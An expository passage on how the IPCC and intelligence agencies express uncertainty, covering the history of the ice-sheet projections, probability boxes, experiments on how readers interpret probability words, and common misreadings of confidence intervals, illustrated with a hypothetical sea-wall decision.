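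The IPCC seems to be keeping the 2010 system for its Seventh Assessment, which is now under way. *Background material* (2026), which organisers wrote for an IPCC workshop in Reading that February and which the IPCC has not endorsed, still refers authors to the 2010 note. The workshop aimed partly to find out whether systematic reviews, which search for and grade studies by fixed rules, could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, propose using such reviews to assess uncertainty in research on how well climate policies have worked. They argue that confidence levels often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate.

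An earlier proposal from some of the people who wrote the guidance would have replaced confidence with five unranked descriptions of scientific understanding, one of them "divergent". A council reading "divergent" would learn that experts have evidence and disagree about what it means, which it could not learn from "low confidence". A proposal for an IPCC expert meeting on high-impact events and tipping points bears more directly on deep uncertainty, but governments deferred it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*.

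### The ice sheets, 1990 to 2007

The IPCC's statements about ice sheets over three decades show how hard it is to describe deep uncertainty in words meant for probabilities. In 1990 the IPCC wrote that a rapid disintegration of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet was "unlikely within the next century". In 1995 it said that a lack of knowledge limited its ability to quantify the risk, but in the next sentence it called the likelihood of a major sea-level rise by 2100 "low". In 2001 it reported wide agreement that major loss of grounded ice was "very unlikely" during the twenty-first century, which on the 2010 scale would mean at most a 10 percent chance.

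The tables of projected sea level in these three reports left out rapid changes in the ice. Kopp and colleagues conclude that the reports' authors treated collapse as improbable when it was ambiguous. Mercer had already warned of collapse in 1978. In 1982, Vivien Gornitz and colleagues estimated that each degree of warming would raise the sea by about 16 centimetres. They cautioned that a rapid disintegration of the ice, which their estimate did not cover, was "not inconceivable".

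By 2007 researchers had observed changes in the ice that their models could not explain. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published that year, concluded that the IPCC could not say whether the flow of ice into the sea would stay steady, slow down or speed up. The report gave no best estimate or likely range for total sea-level rise. Instead it gave the 5th to 95th percentile range of the model results and said that this was not a statement of likelihood. It also included an illustration in which faster ice flow added as much as 17 centimetres by the end of the century under the highest emissions, but it left this amount out of the totals.

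The table in the summary for policymakers gave the warning only in a column heading, which described the range as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flows". The accompanying text added that larger values could not be ruled out.

Scientists disagreed at the time about whether this was right. Some called it courageous not to give users the likely range they expected when the science could not support one. This was a reasonable defence, because "very unlikely" had lasted only one report and another probability would have had no better foundation.

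Critics replied that the printed ranges included some ice processes and left out others, so readers would not know what the numbers covered. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have planned only for the uncertainty quantified in the table, though they do not say how many. They also describe more sophisticated users who coped well. The United Kingdom's 2009 assessment used the IPCC's range plus the extra ice flow for comparison, then developed its own high-end scenario for contingency plans and monitoring.

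Although the defenders were right that the authors should not have assigned a probability, the critics had good reason to object to the table. A planner who has to choose a height will look for a number, and the only totals in the table left out the process that worried the authors most. The authors could have declined to give a likelihood and still printed a high-end figure next to the others. An AI advisor faces the same choice when it can quantify only part of a problem. If it gives the partial figure, it should say in the same sentence what the figure leaves out and how large the missing part could be.

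### Five readings of the 2013 range

In 2013 the IPCC went back to giving likely ranges for sea level rise. It added that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could push the rise substantially above those ranges this century. It had medium confidence that the extra rise would not exceed "several tenths of a meter".

The authors set the ranges at the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model results, which would normally represent a 90 percent probability. But several lines of evidence about how strongly the climate warms pointed to a wider spread than the models gave, so the authors kept the range and lowered the probability, calling it only "likely". On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means at least 66 percent, but the sea-level authors meant about 66 percent. They later explained in a letter to *Science* that there was roughly a one-third chance of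 an outcome outside the range.

Kopp and colleagues found five regional assessments that used the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC author on the team to interpret them. Four treated the range as 90 percent probable, and one treated it as 66 to 100 percent probable. None treated it as roughly 66 percent probable, which is what its authors meant.

This difference could lead a council that misread the range to build the wrong wall. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of a rise above the range is 5 percent when the range is 90 percent probable and 17 percent when it is 66 percent probable. The break-even probability for the high wall was 10 percent. If severe rise means any rise above the range, the low wall has an expected cost of 20 million on the 90 percent reading and 44 million on the authors' 66 percent reading, against 30 million for the high wall.

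The assessors who made this mistake were not necessarily careless. The range came from the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the summary explained the change of label in a footnote to a table. Anyone who traced the numbers back to the models would have found a 90 percent range, but using it would have discarded the authors' judgement that the models understated the uncertainty. The team that chose 66 to 100 percent followed the published definition exactly but missed the intended meaning, because the authors had not followed that definition themselves.

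The caveat about Antarctica had little visible effect, even though it appeared in the chapter text, the chapter's table and the summary's table. Four of the five assessments tried in some way to consider a larger contribution from the ice, but only one gave the caveat as its reason. Kopp and colleagues infer that most of the experts knew about the problem from other sources. A town without such experts would have had only the caveat.

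This evidence is valuable because it comes from trained people doing work that affected real coasts, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about causes. Nobody gave a similar group of assessors the same range with "about 66 percent" printed next to it, so the wording may not be the cause. The assessors might have read almost any official range as 90 percent out of habit. Five documents are also a very small sample, and a finished report doesn't record what its authors discussed or misunderstood. Kopp and all the co-authors have taken part in the IPCC's work, so they know what the texts were supposed to mean, but they are partly judging their own institution.

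### How to build and read a p-box

American states and cities tried other formats after 2013. California and New York City published probabilities along with a separate high-end scenario that had no probability attached. Maryland's assessors drafted tables for both their firmer and their more speculative projections, then moved the speculative projections into the text because they feared that readers of two similar tables would miss the difference in confidence. New Jersey's assessors combined several distributions into a probability box (p-box) in 2019, and the IPCC used the same device in 2021.

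A p-box is a band that contains a set of cumulative probability curves. Each curve gives, for every possible rise in sea level, the probability that the sea will rise by no more than that. To build the box, analysts draw a curve for every distribution they consider reasonable, find the lowest and highest rise at each percentile, and shade everything in between.

For 2100, the IPCC had four distributions for each of two emissions scenarios, one low and one very high. It built a probability box from the two distributions that relied on groups of ice-sheet models, and gave it medium confidence. It then added the cliff-collapse and expert-judgement distributions to make a wider box, which it gave low confidence because evidence about the cliffs was limited and experts disagreed about them.

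With very high emissions, the medium-confidence box gives a range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres above the 1995–2014 average sea level. The lower figure is the lowest 17th percentile in the box, and the upper figure is the highest 83rd percentile. Each of the two distributions therefore puts at least a 66 percent probability on this range, so the authors could properly call the range likely. Neither gives more than a 17 percent chance of a rise above 1.01 metres.

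The low-confidence box gives a range of 0.63 to 1.60 metres. Under all four distributions, the rise has at least a 66 percent chance of falling within this range, but the authors did not call it likely because they had too little confidence in some of the distributions. The rise could also exceed 1.60 metres, with a 17 percent chance of this under at least one distribution.

The two boxes have the same lower end, so the dispute about the ice is almost entirely about the upper end. At the 83rd percentile, the curves in the wider box are at least 0.59 metres apart. This gap measures the ambiguity. The spread along any single curve is ordinary uncertainty, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the model. A council can also pick a height and read off the lowest and highest chance of exceeding it, like the 2 and 15 percent in its own example.

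The Bayesian's complaint about ranges also applies to p-boxes, because the curves are not weighted and one extreme study can stretch the box as far as ten that agree. Separate boxes for medium and low confidence only partly address this. A p-box also hides how the estimates cluster. For sea level rise by 2300 under very high emissions, projections that include collapsing ice cliffs run from 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. The gap exists because experts disagree about whether the cliffs will collapse, but a single range of 1.7 to 16.2 metres would suggest a continuous spread of opinion.

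Another limit of the low-confidence boxes is that they cover only the low and the very high emissions scenarios, because there was too little research on the others. Current policies would lead to emissions well between the two. Kopp and colleagues note that no one can judge, even with low confidence, at what level of emissions the instabilities would begin to matter. An AI advisor should not estimate the missing boxes by interpolating between the two published ones.

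### Storylines and milestones

In 2021 the IPCC also described the dangerous case in words, as a storyline. A storyline is an account of physical events that could unfold together, with no probability for the whole sequence. In the sea level storyline, strong warming breaks up ice shelves earlier than projected, ice cliffs and ice below sea level become unstable around Antarctica, and Greenland loses ice faster than expected. Under high emissions, these processes could cause "more than one additional metre" of sea level rise by 2100. The summary for policymakers shows the storyline as a dashed curve, which follows the highest 83rd percentile of the low-confidence box.

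A storyline can help a council because, unlike a percentile, it describes the events that would have to happen. The council could use some of these events, such as the early loss of an ice shelf, as signposts for raising the wall.

Its official label is less helpful. The IPCC calls this a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, and defines such outcomes as those whose probability is low or "not well known", which are very different things. Kopp and colleagues explain that "not well known" is the part that matters for the ice, although very high emissions are also improbable in themselves. A councillor who sees only the label will probably think the chance is small, which is close to what the IPCC wrote in 1990. An advisor should say that nobody can yet give a reliable probability for this case.

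Another new format shows when the sea might pass milestone heights from 0.5 to 2 metres. It suits adaptation pathways because, for the lower heights, planners mostly need to know when the sea will reach them, not whether it will.

### From projections to the height of a wall

Few planners use the full set of projections, because building codes and land-use rules need a small number of fixed heights. The choice of heights depends on how much risk a community will accept. In 2018 California's officials drew boxes around certain columns in their scientists' table. They recommended the 83rd percentile for projects that call for little risk aversion, and the high-end scenario, which assumed 2.5 metres of global rise by 2100, for those that call for extreme risk aversion. New Jersey's officials worked from different columns.

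The IPCC began to advise on this step in 2019. It wrote that planners who can easily adapt later often prefer the likely range, while those responsible for critical infrastructure also consider higher figures, including those from less certain methods. In 2021 it repeated the advice and pointed out that "likely" still leaves up to a 16 percent chance of a higher rise. This advice is closer to what the council needs than a range alone, because it connects the number to the decision.

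The authors also printed the low-confidence projections for very high emissions in the same tables and figures as the firmer ones, so that planners would not overlook them, as many seemed to have overlooked the 2013 caveat. Maryland's assessors had worried about this layout. Both concerns are reasonable, because planners may miss a speculative figure that appears only in the text and may trust it too much when it has its own column.

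Kopp and colleagues say it is not yet clear which of these will happen. They will judge the new format a success if future regional assessments interpret the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it.

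## Experiments on how readers understand probability words

The five regional assessments can't show whether the IPCC's wording caused planners to misread the 2013 range, but psychologists can test the effect of wording by giving similar groups of people different versions of the same sentence. In many of their experiments on probability words, readers see sentences from IPCC reports and say what number they think the authors had in mind.

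### Three experiments with the IPCC's sentences

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community $10 each to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three sentences, and "more likely than not" appeared in one. For each sentence, readers moved a cursor along a scale to show their best estimate of the probability its authors intended. They also gave the lowest and highest values they thought its authors could have meant.

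One group saw only the probability terms. A second group could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's official table. A third saw the official range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

In the two groups with no numbers in the text, the median reader put "very likely" at 86 percent and "likely" at 67 percent, close to the official meanings. But the median was 33 percent for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC uses "very unlikely" for chances of 10 percent or less. Readers also differed widely, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent.

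Some of the sentences with "unlikely" contained a second negative, such as one about heat waves *not* becoming more frequent, and may have confused people. The double negatives can't be the whole explanation, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term.

When readers saw numbers beside the words, the medians moved to 90, 70, 24 and 17 percent, and the share of best estimates inside the official ranges rose from 47 to 59 percent. Readers also noticed how precise the numbers were. Those who saw the narrower ranges thought "very likely" covered 11 points of the scale, compared with 23 points for those who saw the official range.

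In 2012 the same team published a survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that the respondents' average estimates were 44 percent for "unlikely" and 54 percent for "likely". Their best estimates fell inside the official ranges 21 percent of the time when they saw words alone, 19 percent when they also had the table, and 30 percent when they saw numbers beside the words. Random clicks along the scale would land inside the ranges about 22 percent of the time, because the four ranges cover 22 of its 100 points on average.

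The largest experiment, published in 2014, covered 25 samples in 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes its almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Readers who could open a table of the IPCC's numerical ranges gave best estimates inside those ranges 27 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for readers who saw the numbers in the sentence. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers in the sentence also made readers' interpretations more similar across languages. In a separate comparison, *Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) found that Chinese readers departed from the IPCC's meanings much more than British readers did.

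### Why estimates drift towards the middle

Part of the drift comes from averaging answers near the end of the scale, where readers have much more room to err towards the middle than away from it. If 80 of 100 readers take "very likely" to mean 95 percent, and the other 20 misread the sentence and answer 20 percent, the average is 80 percent even though most readers understood. But medians are much less sensitive to a few bad answers, and the 2009 medians for the low terms were also far too high.

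Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that people tend to interpret probabilities as less extreme than the speaker intended, and that they interpret new information in light of what they already believe. In the 2012 survey, answers varied with readers' politics and their views on the environment. The 2009 experiment found no consistent pattern of this kind, so it is unclear how much of the gap between intended and understood probabilities comes from prior beliefs.

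Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that readers in these experiments took "very likely" to mean 62 percent on average and "very unlikely" to mean 41 percent, and drew the stronger conclusion that the IPCC's language sows doubt about climate change. The experiments don't establish that, because they measured what readers thought the IPCC meant. A reader can think the IPCC sounds unsure and still be convinced that the climate is warming.

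### Why the official table did not cure it

Readers in the 2014 experiment opened the table only about one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues compared ways of presenting the numbers, testing eight sentences from US intelligence reports on 924 people, about half of them Australian. One group saw only the words, a second could click through to the official US table, a third could see the range by holding the mouse over the term, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

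Only 47 percent of the people who had the link clicked on it, and those who did looked at the table for about two of the eight sentences. Wintle and colleagues measured how far each reader's range overlapped the official one. The average overlap was 32 percent for words alone, 39 percent with the link, 40 percent with the mouse and 66 percent with brackets. Among the people who opened the table at least once, the average overlap was only 44 percent.

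| Experiment | Words alone | Table available | Numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national survey, 2012 | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| 24 countries, 2014 | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The figures in the table are the shares of best estimates that fell inside the official range. They are higher in the last row partly because the US intelligence ranges for the extreme terms lie closer to the middle of the scale, where readers tend to put them. The US ranges also don't overlap. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means more than 66 percent and "very likely" more than 90 percent, so a reader who sees both definitions may reasonably conclude that "likely" stops at 90. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's answers shifted less toward the middle of the scale when they saw both ends of the range, such as "66–100%", than when they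 saw only "> 66%".

Adding a numerical range in brackets consistently helps readers, but these experiments are an easy test of it, because a reader who sees "very unlikely (5–20%)" and is asked what "very unlikely" means can copy the answer. Even so, in the 2014 experiment, 60 percent of best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. Some readers may have been careless, and others may have given their own opinion of the climate instead of the authors'. An AI advisor should therefore put the number next to the word every time, and shouldn't assume that the reader has accepted it.

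### Lexicons built from readers' own usage

If readers won't adopt an official definition of a probability word, an organisation could define the word by what readers already take it to mean. Ho and colleagues used data from the 2014 experiment to build two such lexicons for the IPCC's terms. In that experiment, about 340 Americans saw each phrase outside any sentence and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability it meant.

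The peak-value method uses only the best estimates. For each phrase, the researchers plotted how many people chose each number. The boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" is the point where their curves cross.

The second method uses membership functions, which describe how well each probability fits a phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wintle and colleagues, who reused the method, drew each person's function as a triangle. If a reader's lowest, best and highest values for a phrase are *l*, *b* and *u*, the membership of a probability *p* is:

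(*p* − *l*) / (*b* − *l*) if *p* is between *l* and *b*

(*u* − *p*) / (*u* − *b*) if *p* is between *b* and *u*

0 otherwise

Suppose a reader gives 0, 10 and 20 percent for "very unlikely", and 10, 25 and 45 percent for "unlikely". A probability of 15 percent has a membership of 0.5 in "very unlikely" and 0.33 in "unlikely", so "very unlikely" fits better. The two memberships are equal at 16 percent, which is this reader's boundary between the phrases. Ho and colleagues averaged all the readers' membership functions and assigned each probability to the phrase with the highest average membership.

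| Phrase | IPCC | Peak values | Membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

They then tested the lexicons on British and Australian readers of the IPCC's sentences. Readers' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges 27 percent of the time in the UK and 25 percent in Australia, although these readers had access to the IPCC's table. Estimates fell inside the peak-value lexicon's ranges 44 percent of the time in the UK and 41 percent in Australia, and inside the membership lexicon's ranges 50 and 45 percent of the time.

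Little of the gain comes from the new ranges being wider, and so easier to hit, at the ends of the scale. Random clicking would score 25 percent on either new lexicon, only slightly more than on the IPCC's. The test was also fair, because the readers came from different countries than the people whose answers set the boundaries.

The membership lexicon matches ordinary speech, but it also shares its vagueness. In it, "likely" includes a chance of 40 percent, "very likely" covers everything from 75 percent to certainty, and "very unlikely" runs up to 15 percent. The council's high wall is worth its price if the chance of severe rise is above 10 percent, so a council that hears "very unlikely" in this sense can't tell which wall to build. The IPCC's narrower range would have settled the choice, if the council had understood the term. Even with the membership lexicon, at least half of the readers'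 estimates missed the intended range.

In 2016, Budescu urged the IPCC to redraw the boundaries of its probability terms to fit public usage, remove the overlaps between them, and print a numerical range with every term. IPCC writers could narrow the range when they knew more, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)". Printing the range avoids much of the problem with probability words because it gives the precision that the words lack.

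### The intelligence agencies' lexicons

Intelligence analysts faced this problem before climate scientists did. Sherman Kent, who co-founded the Office of National Estimates at the US Central Intelligence Agency, proposed a standard list of probability words and wrote about the problem in a 1964 essay. Ho and colleagues criticize the list because it left gaps between its numerical ranges and did not rest on systematic research into how analysts or their readers understood the words.

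Later lexicons repeated these faults. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics called for US agencies to be more explicit about uncertainty, and the National Intelligence Council ranked eight terms without giving them numbers. The Director of National Intelligence's office added the numbers later. Britain's Defence Intelligence wrote its own list. The two stood as follows in 2015:

| Term | US National Intelligence Council | UK Defence Intelligence |
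|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | above 90% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | not on the list |
| Realistic possibility | not on the list | 25–50% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Very unlikely (in the UK, "highly unlikely") | 5–20% | below 10% |
| Remote | 1–5% | below 10% |

The two lists give different ranges for every phrase they share. For "unlikely", the British range ends at 20 percent, where the American one begins. An 18 percent chance is "unlikely" on the British list and "very unlikely" on the American one, and an 88 percent chance has no British term. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports that "unlikely" means 10 to 33 percent on the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) scale and 10 to 40 percent on NATO's, and notes that organisations rarely test whether readers understand such scales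 as intended. If an AI advisor writes "unlikely" without a number, a British and an American official could apply different lists, and each may feel sure of the meaning.

To build a lexicon for analysts, Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent, could substitute for each of eight phrases. They then tested the lexicon on 27 British analysts, whose judgements fell within its ranges 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for their own agency's lexicon and 53 percent for the American one. The Canadians put "very likely" at 83 percent on average and "almost certainly" at 84 percent, so they treated the two terms as synonyms, although both official lexicons define them differently.

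A larger sample of the public gave a more favourable result than these small groups of professionals. When Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what the US terms meant to them, the answers matched the official ranges reasonably well, though less closely for "unlikely" and "likely". As in the other study, people also read the most extreme terms, here "almost no chance" and "almost certainly", as milder than officially intended. An advisor would use such terms for a rare disaster.

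### "I am 80 percent sure" and "there is an 80 percent chance"

A number doesn't remove all the differences in wording. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, Barack Obama did not know whether bin Laden was there, and he later called it a "55/45 situation". *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) opens with this case. Bin Laden either was in the house or wasn't, so the figure described what US intelligence knew, whereas the same odds on a coin toss would describe chance.

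Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, argue that ordinary English distinguishes epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. It sounds natural to be "75% sure" that the Amazon is longer than the Nile, and odd to give it a "75% chance". The reverse is true for the outcome of two coin tosses. In two years of *New York Times* articles, they found that writers tended to use "sure", "confident" and "certain" for matters that someone could know, and "chance", "likely" and "probability" for matters of luck. Listeners likewise took "I am X% sure" as a sign that the speaker was relying on knowledge of the particular case, and "I think there is an X% chance" as a sign that the speaker was thinking about how often such things happen.

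Løhre and Teigen proposed a different explanation, that it matters more whether the speaker says "I am" or "it is". They found that people would say "I am 70% certain" that someone would win a race, but "it is 60% certain" that the same person would win.

To separate the two effects, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, asked 192 people to rate eight sentences that all gave an 80 percent probability of rain tomorrow. On a scale from 1 (the speaker's own opinion) to 4 (objective fact, calculation or consensus), "I'd say there is an 80% chance" scored 1.8 and "There is an 80% chance" scored 3.0. Changing "sure" to "chance" made no reliable difference on this scale. On a second four-point scale, people rated whether the speaker was thinking about tomorrow's weather in particular or about how often it rains after such signs. Changing "sure" to "chance" did affect this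 rating, but only by 0.13 points.

The two features of language have effects of very unequal size, though Fox and Ülkümen may be right in theory to conclude that they signal different things and that neither matters more. A council will probably notice that "there is an 80 percent chance" sounds more objective than "I think", but it is unlikely to infer from the word "sure" that somebody could find out the answer. An AI advisor that wants to convey this has to say it outright. It should also be careful with "there is", because the phrase can make a rough judgement sound like the result of a calculation.

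### The case for words

The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for EFSA's own scientists, describes the literature as unanimous in criticising probability words used alone. Speakers still use them, and Teigen points to an old finding that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers.

Speakers have some good reasons for using words instead of numbers. A doctor can honestly say that a patient "likely" has flu without being able to defend a figure of 70 percent, and a precise number may suggest a measurement that nobody made. Budescu himself, with the psychologist Thomas Wallsten, proposed that a message should be as precise as the evidence behind it. Listeners seem to agree, since they want numbers less when the probability is poorly known. Words also let experts who disagree endorse the same sentence, which is one reason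 the IPCC chose them.

Other reasons for using vague terms serve the speaker more than the listener. Doctors sometimes tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Teigen reports that patients often recognise this tact, but those who take the word literally can be misled. Vague terms also protect a forecaster, because nobody can easily show that "possible" was wrong.

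The worry about false precision is a sound reason not to give a bare "8.5 percent" for severe sea-level rise, but a weak reason to say "unlikely" instead. Council members may disagree about what the advisor meant by "unlikely", and the word doesn't show them how much the ice models' estimates differ. "Between 2 and 15 percent, depending on the model" is just as modest and shows where the imprecision comes from. Budescu and colleagues similarly advise authors to state the sources of uncertainty and how far research could reduce them. They also advise defining the event precisely, since readers may differ over what counts as a "large" change as well as over "very unlikely".

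One office's experience suggests that professionals can get used to numbers. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit printed numbers beside its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its manager, cited by Wintle and colleagues, reported that analysts resisted at first because percentages looked like scientific measurements, but came to accept the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements. He promoted the project, which had no comparison group.

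### From reading a word to making a decision

Most of these experiments ask readers for a number but not for a decision. Whether a wrong number does any harm depends on the decision. If the sea wall council reads "very likely" as 62 percent when the scientists mean 95, it still builds the high wall, because both figures are far above the break-even probability of 10 percent. But if it reads "very unlikely" as 33 percent, as the median reader did in 2009, it builds the high wall when the scientists' meaning favours the low one. Even with numbers in the text, the median reading was 17 percent, still above the break-even probability. Misreadings of low probabilities are therefore most likely to change the council's choice, if it acts on the number it would give in a survey. The IPCC experiments did not test whether people act on the numbers they give.

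Wording can also change people's choices without changing the probability it conveys. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain". A separate group gave the two phrases the same probability.

Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, looked for this effect in the IPCC's scale, whose terms for low chances are all negative. They compared "unlikely" with "a small probability", and "very unlikely" with "a very small probability". About 200 Americans and 200 British students gave similar estimates for the positive and negative forms. But people thought "unlikely" went better with reasons why a landslide would not happen, such as vegetation holding the ground, and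 less well with reasons why it would, such as a steep slope.

They then had 55 people, mostly students, play a landslide expert who decides whether to evacuate a town. Each person made 48 decisions, half with each wording, and saw the outcome of each one. A correct evacuation earned 20 points and a needless one lost 5. Not evacuating earned nothing if there was no landslide and lost 50 if there was one. The true chances of a landslide were 1, 10, 33 and 66 percent.

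People evacuated more often at every level when they read the positive wording. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6 percent of decisions and evacuated needlessly in 31 percent, compared with 11 and 17 percent for the negative wording. They made more mistakes overall with the positive wording but earned more points.

They earned more because the game's scoring usually favored extra caution. Evacuating was the better choice whenever the chance of a landslide was above about 7 percent. If a needless evacuation had lost players 50 points instead of 5, evacuating would have been the better choice only above about 42 percent, and the same caution would have lost points at 10 and 33 percent. Although the group was small, the experiment is good evidence that wording shifts decisions, but it is no evidence that positive wording improves them in general.

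Juanchich and colleagues nevertheless recommend positive terms for climate risks, reasoning that most governments want people to act. That suits an organisation that has already decided what its readers should do, but not an advisor to a council still weighing 30 million for a high wall against other uses of the money. The researchers also mention a more neutral form that gives both sides, such as "it is unlikely but there is a small probability", which they call cumbersome. Numbers make it shorter, as in "a 9 percent chance of severe rise and a 91 percent chance of avoiding it". The researchers did not test whether numbers would remove the effect on evacuations.

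The players also rated forecasters after imagining that a town had not evacuated and a landslide had killed people. When the warning had used the positive wording, they blamed the forecaster less and said they would trust the next forecast more. An advisor that calls a disaster "unlikely" may therefore lose its readers' trust if the disaster happens, even when its probability was right.

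## Experiments on ranges and confidence intervals

When an advisor replaces "unlikely" with "between 2 and 15 percent", the council still has to work out what the range describes. A range can describe a quantity that already has a fixed value, such as an average, or an event that hasn't happened yet. Readers often confuse the two, including readers with statistical training.

### Three intervals from one tide gauge

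Suppose the town's gauge has recorded the highest surge in each of the last ten winters. These surges average 2.50 metres, and their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary, is 0.21 metres. Assume that they are independent from one winter to the next and follow a bell curve.

A confidence interval is the result of a procedure with a known success rate. If an engineer could observe many sets of ten winters and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval from each set, 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true long-run average. For the town's readings the usual formula is:

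2.50 ± 2.26 × 0.21 / √10

This gives 2.35 to 2.65 metres. The 95 percent is the formula's success rate over all those imaginary sets of winters, not the probability that the true average lies between 2.35 and 2.65.

A credible interval does give that probability. To calculate one, the engineer starts with a probability distribution for the average and updates it with the readings. An engineer who starts with almost no opinion gets 2.35 to 2.65 metres again. If records from nearby ports had led the engineer to expect an average of 2.3 metres, give or take 10 centimetres, the interval would be roughly 2.3 to 2.55 metres.

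A forecast range should contain a future event with a stated probability. For next winter's highest surge, it has to allow for the differences between winters as well as for doubt about the average:

2.50 ± 2.26 × 0.21 × √(1 + 1/10)

The 95 percent forecast range is therefore 2.00 to 3.00 metres, more than three times as wide as the confidence interval. The council needs this range because the wall has to hold back individual surges, not their average. If it used the confidence interval instead, surges would fall outside the range it expected in about half of all winters.

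### How researchers misread confidence intervals

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers. Participants read that a professor had found a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, then marked six statements about it as true or false. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false. Of the researchers, 59 percent accepted the statement that the true average had a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. On average, the researchers accepted 3.45 statements, and the first-year students, who had never taken a class on statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only 3 percent of the researchers rejected all six.

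Miller and Ulrich replied that some of the statements are true under other common meanings of "probability". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues answered in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015) that the problem is not only what the word means. Their argument can be applied to the tide gauge. The engineer might learn that the true standard deviation is 0.15 metres, so the ten winters overstated it by a factor of 1.4. Intervals from samples that overstate it this much contain the true average 99.8 percent of the time. The interval from 2.35 to 2.65 belongs to this group, but also to the group of all intervals computed the same way, which contain the true average 95 percent of the time. The definition of a confidence interval doesn't determine which percentage applies to it.

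García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, objected that participants in the test had to answer every question, with no "I don't know" option, so guesses counted as misunderstandings. They repeated the test with 313 first-year and 158 master's students in Madrid, adding two statements that they considered true. The master's students accepted the added statements more readily than the original six, but the first-year students did not. When 144 of the master's students were asked to mark the answers they would rather have left blank, only 15 marked none. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, add that the truth of one of the added statements is disputed. The criticism weakens the claim that researchers hold firm false beliefs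 about confidence intervals, but there is still plenty of evidence that many don't know what a confidence interval is.

If a council reads a 95 percent confidence interval as having a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, the mistake often does little harm, because a credible interval, which does have that meaning, may have the same endpoints. Mistakes about what the interval covers are worse. Lytsy and colleagues describe a common belief among researchers that 95 percent of repeat studies would produce an average inside the first study's interval, when the true figure is about 83 percent.

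Error bars on charts can also confuse readers. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked published researchers to move two averages on a screen until the difference between them was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 participants did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars, which are drawn the same way but are much shorter. For the tide gauge, standard error bars would run from 2.43 to 2.57 metres. An advisor that draws bars on a chart should therefore label which kind they are.

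Lytsy and colleagues found about 12 studies of confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 students, researchers and clinicians. Many of them misread the intervals, as some planners did with the IPCC's 2013 sea-level range, and experience did not consistently help. Intervals may still be better than the usual alternative, which is to call a result "significant" or "not significant". In one Australian study, 39 percent of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13 percent when they saw a confidence interval.

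These studies mostly concern estimates of fixed quantities, and the review excluded lay readers. They are better evidence about how an engineer will read an advisor's estimate of the average surge than about how a councillor will read a forecast for 2100.

### Forecasts that readers take for something else

Some readers of forecasts don't realise that a picture shows uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this the deterministic construal error. For example, forecasters draw a widening cone on a map to show where a hurricane might go. In one experiment, people who saw the cone inferred that the hurricane would do more damage over time, but people who saw a single path did not.

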